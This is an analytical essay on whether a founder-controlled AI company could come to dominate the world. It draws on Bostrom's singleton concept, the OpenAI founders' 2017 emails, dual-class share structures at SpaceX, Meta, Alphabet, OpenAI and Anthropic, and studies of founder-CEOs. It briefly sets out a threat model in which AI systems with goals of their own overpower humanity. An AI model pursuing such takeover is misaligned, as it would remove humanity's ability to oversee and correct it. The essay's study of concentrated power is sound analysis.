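# Could a technology company come to dominate the world? Founder control, AI talent and the limits set by shareholders and governments

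## What would it mean for a company to become a singleton?

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Founders still run several of them. Some argue that such a company, rather than a state, could use advanced AI to become the single dominant power in the world, with its founder in charge.

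In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Strictly speaking, the singleton is the world order and the company would be the agency at the top of it, but Bostrom uses the word for both.

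The concept is much wider than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. He also mentions that a state, an elite group or an individual could form a singleton by gaining a decisive technological lead. He does not list companies, but a company is an organised group that acts under one direction, so in principle it could qualify. In practice this would be very hard. Every existing company pays taxes it does not set and relies on courts it does not control. A company at the top of a singleton would no longer depend on outside authorities in these ways. It would also be secure against its own directors, staff and machines, because a singleton must be safe from internal threats too.

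Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, though this is not a forecast about companies. Which agency becomes the singleton matters so much because a singleton might be permanently stable, and if it goes bad, there is no neighbouring power left to overtake it or take in its refugees.

Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines this advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It is possible to have the advantage without using it, and the standard example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's online discussion of the book (2014), readers disagreed about whether that monopoly was decisive. One thought that the United States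 could have gained supremacy by bombing. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The people who built the bomb did not get to decide what happened to it, and the point most relevant to companies is Grace's remark that even if the country could have dominated the world that way, any small group involved would have found it hard.

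### What the argument assumes about AI and about companies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Definitions differ in detail. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at outperforming 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which then do better research, so progress speeds up.

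MacAskill and Moorhouse support the idea by comparing growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. The AI total is still smaller, but once it rivals the human total, they expect overall research effort to surge and a century's worth of technological progress to arrive in under ten years. If they are right, a six-month lead would be worth roughly five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

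*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the danger that AI systems with goals of their own overpower humanity from the danger that whoever controls superintelligence takes over. The argument about companies concerns the second danger, human takeover, so it assumes that the AI does what its owner wants. If it did not, the founder would lose power along with everyone else.

A company's shareholders own it, and each share normally carries a claim on profits and one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than managing the company themselves. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence in them. Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations,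 for-profit companies whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

On paper, each layer can remove the one below it. Here, a founder-led company means one where this no longer works well because the founder has lasting control through votes or personal authority. People other than the formal owners can also have leverage. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had moved influence away from shareholders but left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders", parties with large stakes in future profits. An AI start-up can hardly refuse them, because it depends on scarce talent and on the resources of the biggest technology firms.

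### The six premises

The argument that a founder-led company could come to dominate the world has six premises:

1. Founder-led companies have better leadership than governments.
2. They hold the AI talent.
3. One person can decide for the whole company.
4. A lead in AI can become power over states.
5. Shareholders cannot stop the founder.
6. Governments do not stop the company in time.

Leadership, talent and quick decisions are reasons to expect a company rather than a state to take the lead in AI. But even a badly run company with a quarrelsome board might take the lead, through luck or by owning more computers. It is also possible that all three advantages would only make a company very profitable.

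The argument depends most on premises 4 and 6. If a lead in AI does not turn into power over states, the company only gets rich. If governments step in while they still can, they end up holding the lead themselves. The faster a lead turns into power, the less time governments have to notice and respond, so multiplying separate probabilities for the two premises would underestimate the chance that both hold.

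The conclusion needs premise 5 only if the owners would object or if the claim is that the founder would rule alone. A company could dominate the world with its shareholders' full approval, and the agency at the top would then be the board and the shareholders who elect it. The claim that the founder would rule alone is more alarming, and people in the industry were arguing about it long before there were useful chatbots.

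### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear that AI would put too much power in one place. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then among the most advanced AI companies. That December Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. Two months later Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April 2016 he wrote that they had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be "not controlled by any one company or person".

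By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They agreed to set up a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it. In a counterclaim against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said he had demanded to be chief executive and to have a majority of both the equity and the board. OpenAI added that Musk justified his share of the equity by saying he needed $80 billion for a colony on Mars.

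The messages mostly support this. In late August Brockman and Sutskever discussed the matter with Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between. She told Musk that their only non-negotiable point seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread out after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company. On September 4 Brockman described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the equity.

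On September 13 Musk set out a plan for the board. His investment round would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI quoted those words in its court filing but left out the end of the sentence, where Musk wrote that "this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to twelve members, or more likely sixteen. With sixteen, he estimated his own influence at 25 per cent, the minimum he was comfortable with. He wrote that if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". The full plan is much milder than the filing suggests, although Musk had only promised that his control would be diluted.

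On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had also said that he had to be chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said they feared it too. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

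Musk had told the two researchers that their ability to leave was their greatest power. In the email, they disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". If so, the threat of resignation, the main check talented staff have on a founder, would weaken just when it mattered most.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He later proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others declined, and he left the board in February 2018.

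The quarrel went to court, where Musk's lawyers, in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), described the same period as an attempt by Altman and Brockman to turn a charity into a moneymaking enterprise. Altman gave the opposite account at the trial in May 2026. He testified that the founders had not thought AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are", Fortune (2026) reported. He also recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman told the jury that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed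 Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Altman was a defendant testifying against a business rival, so his recollections deserve less weight than the emails, which were not written as testimony. The emails are good evidence that people close to the technology thought shares, board seats and a job title could determine who controlled AGI. They are much weaker evidence that control of AGI would mean dictatorship over anything larger than the company, because in 2017 that was a guess.

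### A powerful company, a captured state, a dominated world

"Dictatorship" in those emails could mean control of the company with the most important technology, control of a country, or control of everything. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

A very powerful company can move markets and influence legislation, and governments may depend on its products, but it is still subject to a state's laws. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, had to defend himself in federal court against a suit that sought his removal. At the time of the verdict, the company was worth $852 billion and heading for what could be one of the largest stock market listings in history (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

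Growth alone does not get a company out of this position. In Grace's 2014 discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive, and would have a modest fraction of world output if it became ten thousand times more productive. He thought a government was much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources and get away with it.

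A company that dominates one state has removed that danger at home, because it can choose or ignore the government that is supposed to regulate it. But other states still have armies, and some have nuclear weapons, so the company can still face threats it is unable to prevent and does not meet Bostrom's definition. How far short it falls depends on the state. A company that captured the government of a small country would gain a safe place to operate. One that captured the government of the United States would have the world's most powerful military behind it, and it would then be hard to say whether the company or the country was dominant.

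To dominate the world, a company would have to be beyond the reach of every government, starting with its own. This is why even Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which takes seriously the prospect of an AGI project becoming a world government, ranks a private company as the least likely kind of project to do so. Christiano did allow that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if AI research capacity abruptly went from a small part of the world economy to most of what mattered. He considered this not too likely, because the change would have to surprise nearly everyone else.

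## How can a founder control a company without owning most of it?

A founder can sell most of a company and still outvote everyone who bought it, because the law does not require every share to carry one vote. In a company with dual-class shares, founders and early insiders usually hold a class with more votes per share than the class sold to the public, though both classes normally have the same claim on profits per share. In 2017 Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of OpenAI's equity, and his co-founders feared that this would put him in control of AGI. With dual-class shares, he could have controlled the company while owning far less of it.

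Fortune (2026) reported that founders' shares typically carry 10 or even 20 votes each. Companies tend to say this lets founders concentrate on the long term, while critics reply that it makes them less accountable. Having more than one class of shares used to be fairly unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter. About 10 per cent of companies that went public in the United States over the previous 45 years had more than one class, against 41 per cent in 2025. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 did.

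### How small a stake is enough?

Suppose that each super-voting share has ten votes and that the founder holds all of them and no other shares. If the founder's fraction of the equity is *f*, the founder has 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* votes that everyone else has. The founder's fraction of the total vote is then

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

If a founder holds a fraction *f* of the equity in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/11 (about 9.1 per cent). With *k* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so at 20 votes it falls to about 4.8 per cent. A founder with 20 per cent of the equity in ten-vote shares has 71 per cent of the votes, and one with 30 per cent has 81 per cent.

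This matters especially for AI companies because they need so much money. A company that raises money by issuing shares normally gives investors some control. But if a founder owns 30 of a company's 100 shares, and those 30 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the company can issue almost 230 new one-vote shares, more than tripling the total number, before the founder loses the majority of votes.

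The founder's share of any loss shrinks as their stake does. At the 9.1 per cent threshold, a founder whose decision costs the company $1 billion bears about $91 million of the loss. The other owners bear the rest but cannot outvote the founder.

### SpaceX

Musk's xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls a frontier AI company. SpaceX went public in June 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed on June 3, details Musk's control. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. The company planned to sell about 556 million Class A shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all. The buyers would get 4.2 per cent of the shares and less than 1 per cent of the votes.

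After the offering, Musk would have 11.3 per cent of Class A, 93.6 per cent of Class B and 82.4 per cent of the votes. The shares he already held came to about 46 per cent of the company. The formula gives almost 90 per cent of the votes for a stake of that size, but his voting power is lower because some of his shares are in Class A and other people own a little of Class B.

Other figures for his voting power have also been published. The same prospectus also gives 84.4 per cent, which includes 350 million shares that Musk could acquire by exercising options and uses a slightly different share count. The figure of 85.1 per cent is his share of the votes before the offering. In August The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported from a newer filing that Musk had a 48.4 per cent stake, including options, and had held more than 82 per cent of the votes since the listing.

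Musk's holding also includes 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares. He can already vote these shares, but he keeps them only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. They carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company, and he would still have a large majority without them.

Besides having weighted votes, Class B holders elect most of the board on their own. Under the charter in the June prospectus, they choose 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which would be six on a board of ten. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. All shareholders together elect the remaining directors, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

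The charter also protects Musk's job. Only a majority of Class B can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive, whereas the directors of an ordinary company could do it themselves. Musk owns almost all of Class B, so in effect nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

Musk could keep this protection with a much smaller stake. A Class B share generally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so the class shrinks as Musk sells. Other people hold somewhere between 380 and 480 million Class B shares, depending on which of the prospectus's share counts one uses. If they kept theirs, Musk would need only slightly more than that for a majority of the class, so four per cent of the company would be enough. With about a quarter of the general vote, he would still choose most of the board and could still veto his own dismissal. Nobody else could build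 a rival block from new shares, because SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities that the charter permits. But SpaceX warned investors that if he sold too much, another holder or group could take over his majority of Class B and effectively control the company.

SpaceX is also a "controlled company", the Nasdaq stock exchange's term for one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Independent directors are the most likely to challenge a chief executive between shareholder meetings, so the exemptions remove a check at companies where other shareholders already cannot outvote the controlling holder or group.

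Institutional investors objected to nearly all of this. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other asset owners with about $5.2 trillion between them, has supported one vote per share since 1985. Six days after the prospectus came out, it wrote to Musk and his board. The letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked for a single class of voting shares, or at least an expiry date for the unequal votes. The council has long argued that unequal votes should end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

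The June charter has no expiry date. Class B shares lose their extra votes when their owner transfers them, except in transfers to family members or certain trusts, or for estate planning. Musk could therefore leave his Class B shares to his children with the extra votes intact. The protection against dismissal, however, applies to Musk by name. SpaceX also makes it hard for small shareholders to sue, so those who dislike how he runs the company can do little except sell.

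Bostrom's singleton has to be safe from internal threats, and Musk is already close to being safe from shareholders and directors. But his votes only settle matters that those two groups decide, so they cannot stop engineers from resigning. The charter also depends on Texas courts being willing to enforce it.

### Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also have dual-class shares. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has long held a majority of its votes with well under a fifth of its shares. Under the formula, 14 per cent of the equity in ten-vote shares carries 62 per cent of the votes. Meta's directors can dismiss him in the ordinary way, but he could then vote in replacements who would reinstate him. His protection is weaker than Musk's because a determined board could remove him for a while, which might matter in a crisis lasting only weeks.

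At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes between them, but neither has a majority alone, so they must agree to use it. In 2019 they handed day-to-day management to Sundar Pichai, who runs the company without a founder's votes. Demis Hassabis, whose "AGI dictatorship" Musk feared in 2017, is in a weaker position still. He runs Google DeepMind, but because he sold the company, he has only as much formal power over it as Alphabet, its owner and his employer, allows.

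### OpenAI

At OpenAI, formal control comes from the right to appoint directors rather than from founders' super-voting shares. When the company restructured in October 2025, its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owned only about a quarter of the equity but could appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Altman received no equity in the restructuring, and the directors can formally dismiss him.

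Such a dismissal might not last. An earlier OpenAI board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Such personal authority can make a company founder-led without any special shares. It is less dependable than Musk's charter because it lasts only while staff and investors want the founder to stay, but no shareholder vote can take it away.

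### Anthropic

Until 2026 Anthropic was the clearest example of a frontier AI company whose founders had chosen not to have extra votes. It is a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this was not enough because, as Anthropic explained, that legal form makes directors answerable only to shareholders. So the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it the power to choose most of the board.

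According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's board had seven seats before the company went public. The Trust filled four, ordinary shareholders two and investors with preferred shares one. The ordinary shareholders' directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. In early October one of the Trust's seats was vacant, so its directors had three of the six votes and no majority, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. It is less clear whether Amodei could have used that vote to keep his own job.

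Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 gave its founders extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the plan would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders. Under the terms set out on October 26 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders own together would receive a single Class F share. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

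Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders also have about 240 million ordinary shares each, together very roughly 10 per cent of the company. A conventional dual-class structure with ten votes per founder share would give them about 53 per cent of the votes, so for now Class F gives them no more control than that structure would. But they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The ten-vote shares they kept would then carry only about 17 per cent of the votes, whereas Class F stays at 50.1 per cent however much they give away and however many new shares the company issues. Class F therefore separates votes from ownership more completely than SpaceX's weighted shares do.

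No single founder controls the Class F share, though. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. With all seven founders still involved, Amodei needs three others to agree with him. Unlike Musk's Class B, the share has an end point. It lapses once the number of the seven still in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days.

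The Trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, who supervise management. Those directors should therefore be able to remove Amodei even if all seven founders object. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the Trust's power and the founders' 50.1 per cent are not shares of the same vote, so they can't be added together. The trustees themselves have no authority over strategy or daily decisions.

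Commentators disagree about how secure the Trust is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded from the registration statement that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the Trust will really take charge only once enough of them have left. Until then, he thinks the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have a special class of shares, with votes on a few specified matters. In the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, loops had found no way for shareholders to override the Trust, but presumed that the unpublished trust agreement lets some large majority of them dissolve it. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only while the employees are unwilling to join them against it. That is still a real limit on Amodei, who would need the support of both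 his co-founders and his employees to overrule the Trust, whereas Musk doesn't need anyone else's support.

A founder may want voting control in order to resist investors who put profit ahead of safety, and this is the most plausible reason for Anthropic's structure. But the same control would also let a founder with worse intentions resist shareholders who want the company to be more careful. Anthropic's listing in 2026 moved it towards founder control, though by a group rather than one person. SpaceX's listing slightly reduced Musk's share of the votes but left him in control. Of the five companies below, only SpaceX gives its chief executive a formal veto over his own dismissal.

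| Company | Founders' equity | Founders' votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Musk: about 46%, without options | 82.4% (prospectus of June 3, 2026) | A majority of Class B, which Musk holds |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: well under a fifth | A majority | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin: a minority | A narrow majority if both agree | The board, which the two can replace together |
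| OpenAI | Altman: none from the 2025 restructuring | No founder majority | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders: very roughly 10% together | 50.1% on general matters, as a group | The board, most of which the Trust elects |

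## Are founder-led companies better led and quicker to decide than governments?

Musk's votes let him do almost anything he likes with SpaceX, but that helps the company compete with governments only if he usually chooses well. People who say that founders lead better than governments tend to argue that founders had to be competent to get where they are, while politicians only had to win elections. They also argue that founders stay for decades, can commit billions of dollars on their own authority, and can ignore anyone who wants results by the next quarter or the next election. Economists have tested parts of this argument, though nearly always by comparing founders with other chief executives rather than with governments.

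### Why investors might accept a founder they cannot fire

The law professors Goshen and Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) that founders want control so they can pursue an "idiosyncratic vision", a plan they believe will beat the market but whose merits they can't prove to outsiders. The usual, less charitable explanation is that control lets founders enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. A founder's vision takes years to carry out, and in the meantime investors who see poor results can't tell whether she is incompetent, lazy or just unlucky. Even with the same information, they might disagree with her about the future. Investors who can fire her may do so just before the plan succeeds, but those who can't have little protection against a bad founder. Some accept that risk because they would share in the gains if she turned out to be right.

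Their example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the company down. At his second company, the investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the greatest successes in business history.

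Goshen and Hamdani don't claim this proves founders right, since Cadillac did well too. Ford's later career is a reason for caution. He bought out his minority shareholders in 1919 and kept making the Model T until 1927, long after many buyers came to prefer General Motors' newer cars. He then had to stop production for months while his engineers prepared the Model T's replacement.

In 2017 two other law professors, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, argued that dual-class shares should not last forever, because the benefits of founder control shrink over time and the costs grow. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, put the trade-off as a sum:

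*Q*(dual) = *Q*(single) + Δ*Q*(leadership and vision) + Δ*Q*(agency)

*Q* is Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company divided by the value of its assets. *Q*(single) is the *Q* that a similar company with one class of shares would have. The leadership term is the extra value of a founder whom outsiders cannot interfere with, and should be positive. The agency term is the damage done by a founder who serves himself, and should be negative. As a company matures, the leadership term shrinks because the founder's original vision is largely fulfilled. The founder also tends to sell shares while keeping control, so he loses less from his own bad decisions and the agency term becomes more negative. Bebchuk and Kastiel did not expect founders to fix this voluntarily, because a founder who gave up his extra votes would lose a lot of power but gain only his own fraction of any rise in the company's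 value.

To test the prediction, Cremers and colleagues matched 563 American dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies, a 14 per cent premium. The premium disappeared after about five years, and after seven to nine years the dual-class companies were worth less than their counterparts. The early premium came mainly from companies with relatively young founders in top positions. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies moved to a single class of shares within ten years.

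This fits the theory, but the causation could run the other way. Investors who are already excited about a company may let its founder demand extra votes, and the premium would then fade as their excitement did. The researchers found no difference in sales growth after listing, so investors may have been following one another's enthusiasm. The averages also predict little about individual companies. Alphabet has been public for 22 years and Meta for 14, well into the period when founder control is supposed to hurt, and both are among the most valuable companies in the world.

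### Are founders better at running companies?

*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) reports the figures most favourable to founders. It covers 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002, of which founders ran 361 at some point. Equal investments in the founder-run companies would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3 per cent a year, or by 4.4 per cent after controls for industry, company age and many other characteristics. Founder-run companies also spent up to 22 per cent more on research and development and up to 38 per cent more on buildings and equipment. In a race to build AI, that willingness to spend probably matters more than the stock returns.

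The returns are puzzling, though, because share prices should already have reflected any reliable advantage from founders. Fahlenbrach found no good explanation for an effect this large. An earlier study of 47 founder-run companies had found no overall effect on returns. *Founder-CEO Presence and Post-IPO Outcomes* (Honjo and Ikeda, 2026) found no significant improvement in financial performance under founders after listing in Japan's markets for young companies.

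A basic problem with comparisons like these is that founders who do well keep their jobs. Economists therefore study sudden deaths, which remove chief executives for reasons that usually have nothing to do with the company's performance. *Founder CEOs and innovation*, by Lee, Kim and Bae, examines such deaths at American listed companies between 1979 and 2002. It measures innovation by counting patents, with more weight given to those that later patents cited often. Replacing a founder with a professional manager was associated with a 43.8 per cent fall in this measure, even after allowing for research spending. This is good evidence that founders help companies innovate, at least in ways that lead to patents.

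*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) examines share prices after the sudden deaths of 152 chief executives between 1980 and 2012. Shares fell by only about 1 per cent on average over four days, because very large rises and falls partly offset each other. When a founder under 59 died, shares fell by 5.9 per cent on average, and when a founder over 65 died, they rose by 7.0 per cent. The gap between the two age groups was smaller for chief executives in general. The paper suggests that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would amplify the effects of both high and low ability.

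Investors also seem to have predicted which deaths would harm their companies. Over the next three years, the third of companies whose share prices reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, while the third whose share prices reacted best failed 5.7 points less often. Musk is 55, and Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, so on age alone they belong to the group whose deaths investors would see as a loss.

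Manufacturers run by their founders tend to be worse managed day to day than others. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) is based on interviews with plant managers at about 13,400 manufacturers in 32 countries. The interviewers scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, such as whether the company tracks its performance, sets sensible targets and promotes people on merit. Companies owned and run by their founders averaged 2.5, against 2.95 for the rest, and scored lower than companies with any other type of owner, including governments. Differences in country, industry, size and similar factors accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Founder-run companies were also 9.4 per cent less productive, and their managers tended to overrate how well the companies were run. Scores rose when a founder-run company changed hands, and rose most when the founder stayed on as the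 main owner but let an outsider manage it.

Bennett and colleagues warn that these are correlations. The companies they studied had between 50 and 5,000 employees, so we can infer little about Meta from the results. Government-owned factories are also a poor stand-in for a defence ministry. Still, I would not expect someone who is good at choosing what to build to be equally good at running a large organisation, and a company that dominated the world would be the largest organisation ever.

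### The founders nobody studies

Most failed founders never appear in these comparisons, a problem known as survivorship bias. If 1,000 founders each bet their whole company on a coin toss five times in a row, about 31 will win every time. They will look gifted at making bold decisions, but each has only an even chance of winning a sixth bet.

Real founders do have skill, but the same filter applies to them. Fahlenbrach drew his sample from lists of the largest American companies, which exclude start-ups that failed early. Fewer than one in a hundred founders who raise venture capital will take the company public and still be running it with voting control three years later. The results look worse for founders when the sample includes companies that have not yet gone public. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2015) examined more than 6,000 private companies and found that those whose founders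 had kept control were worth significantly less than those whose founders had given it up, especially among companies at least three years old. This may be partly because weak companies find it harder to attract the investors who would take control away.

Survivorship can also give founders more power than their ability justifies. According to *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), some chief executives have great influence over their boards because people see them as uniquely valuable. A long run of successful gambles would create that perception whether or not the founder was skilled.

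### Does it help to stay for decades?

Musk has run SpaceX since 2002, and in that time the United States has had four presidents. A founder who knows he will still be in charge in ten years can start projects that an elected leader would hesitate to pay for. In Britain, by contrast, one government promised a supercomputer in Edinburgh in October 2023, and the next shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

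But long tenure is an advantage over democracies, not over all governments. Xi Jinping, for example, has led China since 2012. Limbach, Schmid and Scholz found that a company's value first rises and then falls with its chief executive's time in office, so longer tenure does not always help. The turning point depends on the economic environment.

States also have procedures for replacing leaders who die. Slobodian (2026), in *Tech oligarchs hack the firm, gain near-total authority*, points out that SpaceX has no designated deputy or formal line of succession. If Musk died, whoever inherited his shares would choose his successor. If the US president died, a new one would take office within hours, even if many people disliked the replacement.

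### How quickly can each side act?

Companies have recently been much faster than governments at building and reorganising AI projects, but governments have acted with the same urgency in emergencies, on arguably harder tasks.

| Project | Starting point | Result | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus data centre | Work began on the site, 2024 | 100,000 AI chips installed | 122 days | Roughly $3 billion for chips |
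| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Weak model release, April 2025 | New division, June 2025 | Under 3 months | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Funding announced, November 2023 | 5,448 AI chips in full service, July 2025 | About 20 months | £225 million |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | Law ordering a plan, January 2021 | Pilot programme, January 2024 | 3 years | $2.6 billion proposed |
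| Manhattan Project | General Groves appointed, September 1942 | First atomic test, July 1945 | 34 months | About $2 billion at the time |
| Operation Warp Speed | Launch, May 2020 | First vaccine authorised, December 2020 | 7 months | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 |

Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, is the best example of a founder-led company moving quickly. xAI installed about 18 times as many chips as the British government did for its Isambard-AI supercomputer, in about a fifth of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts Britain's time from the funding announcement and xAI's from the start of work on the site. xAI also moved into an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a new building.

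xAI built Colossus quickly partly because it was willing to take legal risks. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran many of them before it had permits. Residents and environmental groups objected, but in July 2025 the county health department approved 15 of the turbines. A public agency could hardly have done the same. But xAI could do it only because the local authorities let it continue, so even Colossus depended on a government.

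Meta's reorganisation is the clearest example of one person committing a huge sum. After developers reacted badly to Meta's Llama 4 models in April 2025, Zuckerberg had Meta pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. By the end of June he had put Wang in charge of a new division devoted to superintelligence. The US National Science Foundation's annual budget is smaller, at about $9 billion, and Congress has to approve it.

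The National AI Research Resource, meant to give American academics access to computing power, was still a pilot three years after Congress asked for a plan. Zuckerberg could decide quickly at Meta, but he had to keep changing his decisions. The company split up its new division in August and cut about 600 jobs from it in October.

The Manhattan Project moved quickly because the government delegated authority to General Leslie Groves. Within days of taking charge, he had approved a site in Tennessee and obtained the highest priority for scarce materials. The army then moved about 3,000 people off the land. Groves had something like a founder's authority over one task, plus powers that no founder has, but the government could have dismissed him at any time.

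Officials running Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, backed several companies at once and paid for manufacturing before they knew which vaccines would work. They also used emergency law to give manufacturers priority for supplies. The programme deserves only part of the credit for the first vaccine, which was Pfizer's, because the company had declined federal development money and accepted only an advance order worth $1.95 billion. Moderna, which took development money, received authorisation for its vaccine a week later.

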